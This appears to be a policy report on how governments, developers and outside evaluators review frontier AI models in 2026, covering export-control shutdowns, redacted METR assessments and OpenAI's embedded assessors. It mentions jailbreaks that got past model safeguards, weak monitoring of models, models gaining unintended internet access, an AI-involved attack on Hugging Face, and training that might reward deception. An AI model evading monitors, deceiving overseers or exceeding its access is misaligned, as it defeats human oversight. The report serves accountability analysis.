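| How long can a review last? | A maximum period, then release unless the government invokes a specific legal power | Up to 30 days before release to partners, with no rule for what follows |
| Who gets early access? | Published criteria for choosing organisations | A joint choice by the developer and the government |
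| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | Written reasons and an appeal to another authority | No appeal |
| What will the public learn, and when? | Annual statistics and prompt notice of restrictions | No duty to report publicly |

The five questions matter to different people. A developer wants to predict, before training ends, whether the government will want to review the model. A hospital or bank that builds its software on a model needs to know whether the government might suddenly cut off access. A legislator has to judge whether officials treat companies consistently. Independent researchers would benefit most from an answer to the third question, because De Mooy found no published criteria for choosing the roughly 100 organisations that had early access by August.

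Under her proposal for the second question, a model would go on sale automatically when time runs out, so a slow or understaffed agency could miss a real danger. Bearman noted that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the short time developers gave them. A longer limit would help, but some limit is necessary, because without one the government could keep a model from the public without ever deciding it was dangerous.

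### How much needs to be secret

The NSA has good reasons to keep the test itself secret. Suppose that its benchmark contained 200 hacking tasks and that a model became covered if it solved 60% of them. If the NSA published the tasks, a developer trying to avoid designation could train its model to fail them while keeping its other hacking skills. The tasks and their solutions could also end up in a developer's training data by accident. The model would then score well because it had seen the answers, and the NSA would learn little about its ability to attack an unfamiliar system.

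The tasks might also help attackers. A realistic benchmark could include unpatched flaws or methods the NSA itself uses. If a model's results were published, a foreign government could learn which kinds of attack AI had just made feasible and which American systems were exposed.

These reasons apply much less to the rest of the process. An examination board publishes its syllabus, its marking rules and its appeals procedure, but keeps the questions secret until the day of the exam. The NSA could do something similar:

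- **Categories.** It could disclose that it looks for the ability to find unknown flaws or to take over a network without human help. OpenAI and Anthropic already describe such abilities publicly, so attackers would gain very little.
- **Standard of evidence.** It could disclose whether it designates a model when tests show the danger, or whenever they fail to rule it out. As the disputes over inconclusive tests show, that choice can decide the result.
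- **Procedure.** It could publish who decides, how long they have, what reasons they must give and who hears an appeal, none of which would help anyone to break into a computer.

One drawback of publishing the categories is that a company could try to keep its models just outside them, though it would have to do so without knowing the tasks or the required score. De Mooy compared this arrangement to export controls on encryption, where the government published the key lengths that triggered a rule but kept its assessment methods classified.

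Hacking ability is harder to measure than the length of an encryption key. De Mooy suggested using training compute or a public description of capabilities as a first screen, followed by classified tests. She acknowledged that developers can stay under a compute limit or use little compute to improve a model after its main training.

When a test is secret, outsiders also have to trust the people who run it. De Mooy wrote that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, to stop publishing its assessments of models. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked officials at the centre, by then renamed, to report informally to a White House office. These reports make the government's assessments harder to treat as independent, though they don't show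 that anyone changed a technical finding.

One blogger worried in *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* that an administration could use a pause before release to influence how a model describes politics, but offered no evidence that this has happened. Published categories would make such abuse easier to spot, because a developer could object if officials reviewing a model's hacking abilities asked about its views on immigration.

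### The order that shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government soon restricted two models without using the new process. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop any foreign national from using either model without a licence, even inside the United States. The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer because it had no quick way to tell which users were foreign nationals.

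The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, who had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior adviser on AI, said the bypass was serious and could help make a cyber weapon work, and he accused Anthropic of refusing to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic thought the bypass was narrow and had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

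Anthropic later published test results that support its account. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models found the same flaws, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate how to exploit one flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried on this task could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat them on commercially available models. The R Street Institute quoted a cybersecurity researcher who had reviewed the findings and thought Amazon's researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask.

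The government may still have had reason to worry about the safeguards. The Stack reported that, four days before the shutdown became public, an official at the UK AI Security Institute had described "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak" of Fable 5. Such a jailbreak would have been much more serious than the one Amazon found. Anthropic said on 12 June that no tester had yet completed a universal jailbreak.

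The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as a confidential notice telling a particular company that it now needs an export licence. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the legal theory novel, because the department had long held that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

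For outside researchers, the shutdown was worse than a typical restricted release because it took away access they already had. Anyone studying Fable 5 lost black-box access overnight, whether or not their work involved hacking. The order's wording also covered the British institute's staff, who had been testing the safeguards in dispute. On 26 June, the department let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, in a letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, so being an independent evaluator was not enough to qualify.

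The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to powerful models, staff to help with testing and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. It also opened a programme for security researchers to report jailbreaks they had found in Fable 5.

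The programme let researchers report problems, but the episode also gave developers a reason to be wary of outside testing. If a report of a minor bypass can lead to a product being taken off the market, a company may prefer testers who have agreed to report only to it. A clear public standard for when a jailbreak justifies a shutdown would reduce that incentive. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, proposed a standard that would score a jailbreak partly on how much it adds to what existing tools can do.

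No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Anthropic could ask for licences, but only from the department that had imposed the restriction. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A lawsuit is a poor remedy for a restriction that lasts less than three weeks, since the government can lift it before a judge decides.

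### The limits on GPT-5.6

The government took a gentler approach with OpenAI. Two White House offices asked the company to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners. Quartz (2026) put their number at 20. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The Information reported that Altman told OpenAI's staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

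OpenAI opened the preview on 26 June. Only organisations with an account representative at OpenAI could take part, and nobody could sign up independently. These terms favoured large business customers and could leave a small research group with no way to apply, even if it was well qualified to test GPT-5.6.

The limits ended on 9 July, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public after receiving what Fortune (2026) called a green light from the government. Weeks of talks that included the commerce and treasury secretaries had preceded the approval. Outside researchers had waited 13 days for a model they had never had, so they lost much less than when Fable 5 disappeared. Because of the delay, though, the first customers were using GPT-5.6 before most independent researchers could check OpenAI's claims about it.

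OpenAI had no formal decision to appeal. It described its cooperation as voluntary and wrote that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default. But the request came while Fable 5 was still offline, so OpenAI knew what the government could do to a company that refused. Kessler made the threat explicit in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in Trump's order.

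The government had a plausible reason for caution in both cases, and both restrictions were short. But it did not publish a test that either model had failed or the conditions for lifting either restriction. Moving the decision from a developer to the state removed the developer's commercial interest, but it left outsiders without the criteria or evidence they would need to contest the decision.

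### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord on the companies' own controls. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that each company would set up "robust internal controls" and work with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether those controls were effective. A committee of the company's board would evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the text left open the possibility that its steps would later become law.

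The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed the dates that the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Create an internal safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
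| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

Nothing fixes when the auditors must finish their work.

The accord commits all six companies to some outside assessment, whereas Executive Order 14409 gave independent evaluators no clear role. How much the accord helps will depend on what the auditors are allowed to examine. An auditor could check that a company's controls work without checking whether its model is dangerous. For example, the auditor could confirm that the right committee had met, read the test results and signed the determination, without rerunning any tests. The company also chooses the auditor, whose reports go to the company's board.

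## Anthropic's AI research threshold and METR's redacted reviews

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models, was already examining Anthropic when Anthropic and five other companies signed the White House accord. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which determines whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. METR published its conclusions in November, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

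### What the threshold measures

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic explained that it had updated its AI research threshold since its previous report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the new threshold as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates" that results from automating AI research.

Anthropic treats a doubling in the pace of progress as an early warning. A doubling gives a company two years of progress in one, which is far less than the increase Anthropic worries about most. In that case, each model helps to build a better one, and progress compounds until effective scale grows between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold in a single year.

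To track the pace, Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score that combines results from many benchmarks. If models gained r₀ points a year in an earlier period and gain r₁ points a year now, the acceleration is

a = r₁ / r₀.

The threshold counts only the part that comes from AI. If AI accounts for a share s of the increase, the relevant figure is

1 + s(a − 1).

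If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the AI-driven speed-up is 1.8, which is below the threshold. But the threshold compares today's pace with the pace before AI helped at all. If AI was already making research 10% faster in 2024, the figure rises to 1.98. A modest assumption about the earlier period can therefore move a company from clearly below the threshold to almost exactly on it.

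Anthropic also tests how close its models are to replacing its researchers. In one internal test, a model has to find the root cause of problems that staff have already solved. The test excludes problems that Mythos Preview diagnoses reliably. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could stand in for its whole research staff. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. "Model 2", which Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release, scored 62.8%.

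Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the capabilities index, which Mowshowitz estimates is about a month of progress. He guesses that the index understates Model 2's abilities because Anthropic built it for research and did not give it the usual range of general skills. If he is right, the main measure of acceleration could miss some of the models that contribute most to that acceleration.

### Observed and expected speed-ups

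The threshold applies if Anthropic either observes the speed-up or expects it. These two conditions can lead to different conclusions because a company can establish an observed trend only from several existing models, spread over months.

If a company's pace of progress rises steadily over a year from its old rate to twice that rate, its average acceleration for the year is a factor of 1.5. On the last day the factor is 2, and if the trend continues it will reach 2.5 six months later. The company could honestly report that it has observed an acceleration of 1.5 and expects 2.5.

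Using expectations gives an earlier warning, which is the purpose of the threshold, but outsiders find a forecast much harder to check. They can check a claim about past progress against published benchmark scores, while a forecast depends on the company's plans, its unreleased models and its judgement about what might slow the work down.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR (2026) first reviewed Anthropic's reasoning about automated research in connection with the February Risk Report. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but thought Anthropic had not shown this. Anthropic had surveyed its own staff, and METR criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

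METR agreed with the conclusion because of what had emerged since the release of Opus 4.6, including the results of its own tests. On the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all the research itself. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's case also relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR did not assess whether the company was right to leave that evidence out.

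The August report covered models up to 15 July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) relayed the main public findings: Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's production systems, and AI was making research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR could read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

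The public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two and Anthropic leaned towards a lower figure. But nobody can measure the speed of research to within 2%, and readers could not know that the company considered the question so close. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

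Because of the August finding, Anthropic's policy did not require an external review, and Mowshowitz points out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested one. METR saw the private report because Anthropic had agreed to a separate study of its research.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the study, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

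METR relied on scores that Anthropic supplied because it did not test the unreleased models itself, and had not asked to. It could, however, ask the researchers to explain the scores. It also learned when each internal model had become available to most employees, so it could place the unreleased models on the same timeline as the released ones.

Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise kept to its old pace. Adding the newer internal models made a lasting change in pace look more likely and raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

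METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Its figures measure several different things:

| Estimate | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times | Growth in Anthropic's index scores compared with the earlier period (95% interval: 1.5–2.8) |
| 1.1–2.9 times | The same comparison under other choices of analysis |
| 1.4 times | The same comparison with other developers' models included |
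| About 2 times | METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks |
| About 12 times | How much faster staff felt the best internal model made their own work |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It does not account for the choice of models or the assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR thought the 1.4 figure might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

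The last figure came from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and many quick experiments produce nothing useful.

METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the later increase look larger than it was.

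### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80%, though this was a very uncertain guess. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus.

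If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, an overall acceleration of 2 gives an AI-driven speed-up of 1.8, while 1.3 gives 1.24 and 3 gives 2.6. METR's numbers therefore do not settle whether Anthropic had observed a doubling because of AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought that the company had already crossed the threshold. Someone who chose another baseline or attributed less to AI could reach a different view from the same figures.

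METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the main items METR had seen but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

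According to METR, Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that confidential details could help its competitors move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but he made the same argument and said the details were commercially sensitive. McCandlish is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who decide whether the company has crossed the threshold.

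There is a serious safety argument for these redactions. If the danger is that AI research is moving too fast, publishing ways to speed it up would increase that danger. A competitor that learned which bottleneck Anthropic had overcome, and how, might save months of work. In its August report, Anthropic had already said that it speeds up development elsewhere, including through the spread of its research and the investment its success attracts.

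But the same information is also commercially valuable to Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. An outsider cannot tell how much the company would have withheld if secrecy had no commercial value. There was at least a natural time to publish the flaws that Mythos Preview found, once developers had repaired the software, but a research method has no equivalent date. Anthropic could want to protect it for as long as it gave the company an advantage.

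The argument is also much stronger for some kinds of evidence than for others. A description of a training technique could help a rival directly. An estimate of how much faster algorithms are improving would mostly show a rival that improvement is possible, which METR's published conclusion already shows. The one-sentence admission in August that Anthropic might have exceeded a factor of two described no method, so this argument could hardly justify withholding it from the public.

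Details of bottlenecks are a harder case. Knowing that Anthropic is short of computing power rather than ideas, for example, could help a competitor decide where to spend its money. Anthropic might still publish such details after a delay, or publish hashes of the withheld documents now, as it did with Mythos Preview's discoveries.

METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to put it together. This ambiguity makes the redactions a bigger problem. Readers would mainly need to trust METR's honesty if the hidden data clearly supported one conclusion, but here they also have to trust its judgement, because another competent team might reach a different conclusion. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on it "much more than would be ideal."

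Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. He also endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Officials could then read the full evidence without giving it to competitors, but a subpoena would not help researchers outside government who might want to repeat the analysis.

### The October review of misalignment

METR had reviewed a different part of the August report two weeks earlier. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or to the training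 meant to make the models behave well.

They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. This is a more serious criticism than finding gaps in the evidence, because a reassuring result is weak evidence if the method would probably have produced it either way.

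Anthropic's argument also depends on the limits of its models. The first of its eight main claims is that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they would struggle to plan and carry out something harmful without being detected. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepted that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. A more capable model could make it false, so a finding of low risk in July is weak evidence about the risk from models that arrive in December.

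After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Other readers also had some reason to doubt the monitoring, because Mowshowitz pointed out that models had received unintended internet access 141,006 times in one of Anthropic's evaluations, and that the company did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its records.

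In both the misalignment section and the section on automated research, the private version was less reassuring than the public one. This does not show that Anthropic made the cuts to look better. Detailed examples of weak monitoring might help a model or an attacker evade it, so the security case for withholding them is stronger than the case for withholding a rough estimate of research speed. The company also published much embarrassing material it could have withheld, including repeated mistakes in training. Still, a reader of a redacted Risk Report has reason to think its conclusions are somewhat more optimistic than the full evidence would support.

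### Who set the terms

Anthropic's control over what METR could publish differed between the two studies:

| | Misalignment review (October) | Acceleration assessment (November) |
|---|---|---|
| What METR examined | The internal Risk Report | The private Risk Report, internal data and interviews |
| Anthropic's power over the text | Could redact any part or veto publication | Could redact non-public information |
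| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the most informative evidence |

Jurkovic and colleagues changed some wording after hearing from Anthropic but kept all their conclusions. They described their review as relatively lightweight. They had started before Anthropic announced a new policy on independent evaluators, so they expected different terms in future. Anthropic cut nothing from the review it could have suppressed entirely, but cut a great deal from the one it had less power over. The most likely reason is that the second team saw much more that was worth hiding from a competitor. Reviewers with deeper access can therefore reach a better-informed verdict that the public is less able to check.

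METR controlled its own methods and conclusions in the November assessment. Anthropic could decline individual requests, although METR got more access than it had expected. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached a conclusion about this division and could report only that the check had not happened.

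In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR could not hold Anthropic to account because it had too few staff, was too close to the company, and Anthropic could take away any authority it had. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. Gyges compared this with accounting, where an auditor with such ties might have to step aside.

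One member of the November team had also received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. METR disclosed this, and a colleague who had no such conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

The criticism that METR lacked authority is hard to answer, because METR could not demand a document, restore a deleted paragraph or overrule a determination. The evidence that closeness to Anthropic softened its conclusions is weaker, since METR criticised the company's reasoning in May, October and November and contradicted its public position on the threshold. A more hostile reviewer might have been readier to criticise Anthropic, but Anthropic would have been less likely to give one access.

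### The determination of 10 November

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. A prospectus is the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. In the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic said it had relied on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models."

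A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the system card judged only Mythos 5.2, while the prospectus was a forecast about Anthropic's research as a whole.

The timing is weak evidence that METR caused the change. Anthropic had already warned in an earlier version of the prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in September it had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. The forecasts that METR examined were also Anthropic's own, so the company already knew about them.

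METR may still have made the announcement harder to delay. After an outside evaluator published an estimate of about two, Anthropic would have struggled to keep telling investors that the threshold was merely close. But the company did not adopt METR's view that the July models had plausibly crossed it. By relying on expected progress, Anthropic could reach the same result without revising its August statement. The determination therefore depended partly on forecasts, which were among the evidence that Anthropic had removed from METR's assessment.

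Meeting the threshold raises the question of whether Anthropic's precautions are ready. Its policy lists four things that it plans to complete by then:

- ambitious research into protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers
- comprehensive records of critical AI development, with AI checking them for problems
- systematic tests of its models' behaviour
- an internal team that is better at defeating the company's safeguards than everyone in its bug bounty programmes combined.

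Mowshowitz judged from the August report that Anthropic was not close to completing them all.

The determination could also mean that Anthropic must get an external review of its next Risk Report if it heavily redacts the public version. Anthropic could argue that a determination about expected progress does not trigger this rule, because the company has not found that any particular model crossed the threshold.

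## OpenAI's embedded assessors: access promised and access given

METR saw a great deal at Anthropic but could publish only part of it. OpenAI's embedded assessors, outside researchers who work inside the company, are limited at an earlier stage, because OpenAI decides which models and records they can examine. This limit did not result from a threshold determination, and OpenAI did not exclude anyone on the grounds that a model was too dangerous. The case bears on how useful an advance promise of access is when the developer also defines its scope.

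### The promises of September

Anthropic was the first to pledge to embed independent evaluators and give them an employee's access. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack alarmed the field. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes him as offering "employee-like access". Constantin's *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (2026) reports that he also offered evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish their findings.

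Taken literally, "employee-like" access would have been a generous minimum. An employee can come across a document that nobody thought to mention, ask a colleague about a strange result and keep investigating. But the term has no fixed meaning, since a large company doesn't show every employee everything.

Ten days later, OpenAI announced that outside groups would assess its models during training as well as just before launch. Constantin points out that this version named no partner and set no access terms. Evaluators might come into the offices for the most sensitive work, as OpenAI had allowed before. The company was in talks with METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Both had already investigated the Hugging Face attack.

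OpenAI published its principles for such work the same day, and Constantin (2026) describes them in *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test*. OpenAI wanted assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Assessors would ask whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards a model for deception. OpenAI said they should have enough access to "challenge our assumptions". Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

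Apollo Research, which tests AI models for covert misbehaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and nobody can test those by sending prompts. A day later, Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions.

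### What the four assessors agreed to

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The four organisations' agreements differ considerably. The table draws on the excerpts and commentary in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from partway through training.

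| Assessor | Scale | What it can examine | Who sets the priorities | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Six people for four months | At first, selected models (some unreleased), checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | Apollo tests four set claims | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | Samples of checkpoints, model transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR, within that run | Findings, subject to redaction |
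| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, many transcripts and safety case documents | Transluce reviews OpenAI's alignment tests and can ask for more access, which OpenAI grants or refuses | A report on released models only, subject to redaction |
| Goodfire | A team of interpretability researchers | Model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training | The work mainly serves OpenAI's researchers | Lessons and findings as the work goes on |

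This is much more than black-box access. Transluce can run some of its own tests and read the models' raw reasoning, which is the text they write while working towards an answer. METR can look for failures that OpenAI's own monitoring missed. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

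The access is also less than Altman promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI deserved credit for choosing credible partners without being forced to, but he did not think the agreements met Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI had presented them as fulfilling the White House accord, which asks only for an outside auditor, and had not mentioned the pledge of 12 September.

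METR has the most freedom to set its own priorities and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more, though only for a single training run. OpenAI's choice of run seems fair, because choosing a smaller one would have given it more room to pick a flattering example. But if the worst behaviour occurred in a different run, METR could miss it no matter how good its work was.

Goodfire has the weakest claim to be checking OpenAI on the public's behalf. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. That refusal shows Goodfire is not desperate to please OpenAI, but its job here is still to help OpenAI.

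### What OpenAI can keep out of the reports

Apollo's terms let OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. That restriction is useful but will be hard to enforce, because an embarrassing finding from inside a company will usually rest on confidential evidence. Transluce's terms cover intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could include nearly everything an embedded assessor learns.

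Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one of them. This is a serious gap because one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, and OpenAI's assessments are supposed to focus on training and internal use. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping its next model's capabilities from competitors. Delaying publication until the model's release, or for a fixed number of months, would protect most of that interest without permanently keeping the findings from the public.

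Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can therefore compare the public report with the full one, so someone besides OpenAI's managers will see what was left out. Transluce can raise disputes about access or redactions with its contact at OpenAI, then with the company's executives and the committee, or it can go to the committee directly. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, so it is not an external adjudicator.

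Transluce and its staff take no payment for the pilot, so Transluce has no obvious financial reason to be lenient with OpenAI. OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. It must also approve each embedded person, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds for rejecting someone who will handle the company's secrets, but a company could probably also use confidentiality as a pretext to keep out a particular critic.

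### Talking to employees

Two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. She told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". She also objected that no assessor can read the company's Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work.

Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if it establishes the finding independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement, called an attestation.

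Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. If the monitoring records Apollo has show a two-day gap, Apollo can report the gap on its own authority, subject to redaction. If the records for that weekend are outside its scope, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo cannot publish the account, but it can tell the public that OpenAI declined and how this limits the conclusions.

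A rule like this is reasonable because employees can be wrong about projects they don't work on, and a passing remark is poor evidence for an accusation. A formal statement also makes the company responsible for its accuracy. Access to Slack is harder to give than it seems because staff messages contain personal matters, legal advice and customers' secrets, but OpenAI could still let assessors search a few relevant channels under supervision.

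The pre-approval rule is harder to defend. An employee who is not on the approved list can warn Apollo about a problem only with the company's knowledge. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, but assessors have to know whom to ask for, and Apollo may never have heard of the employee with the most worrying information.

### The dismissal of three researchers

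By 9 October, before any of the agreements, OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety, accusing them of sharing confidential information with METR. The three later said they feared that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak's job therefore involved dealing with outside evaluators. The accusation and the researchers' concern can both be well founded, since someone who thinks a company has agreed to share too little may share more than it agreed to. Whether dismissal was justified depends on what the three passed on and what they were allowed to discuss.

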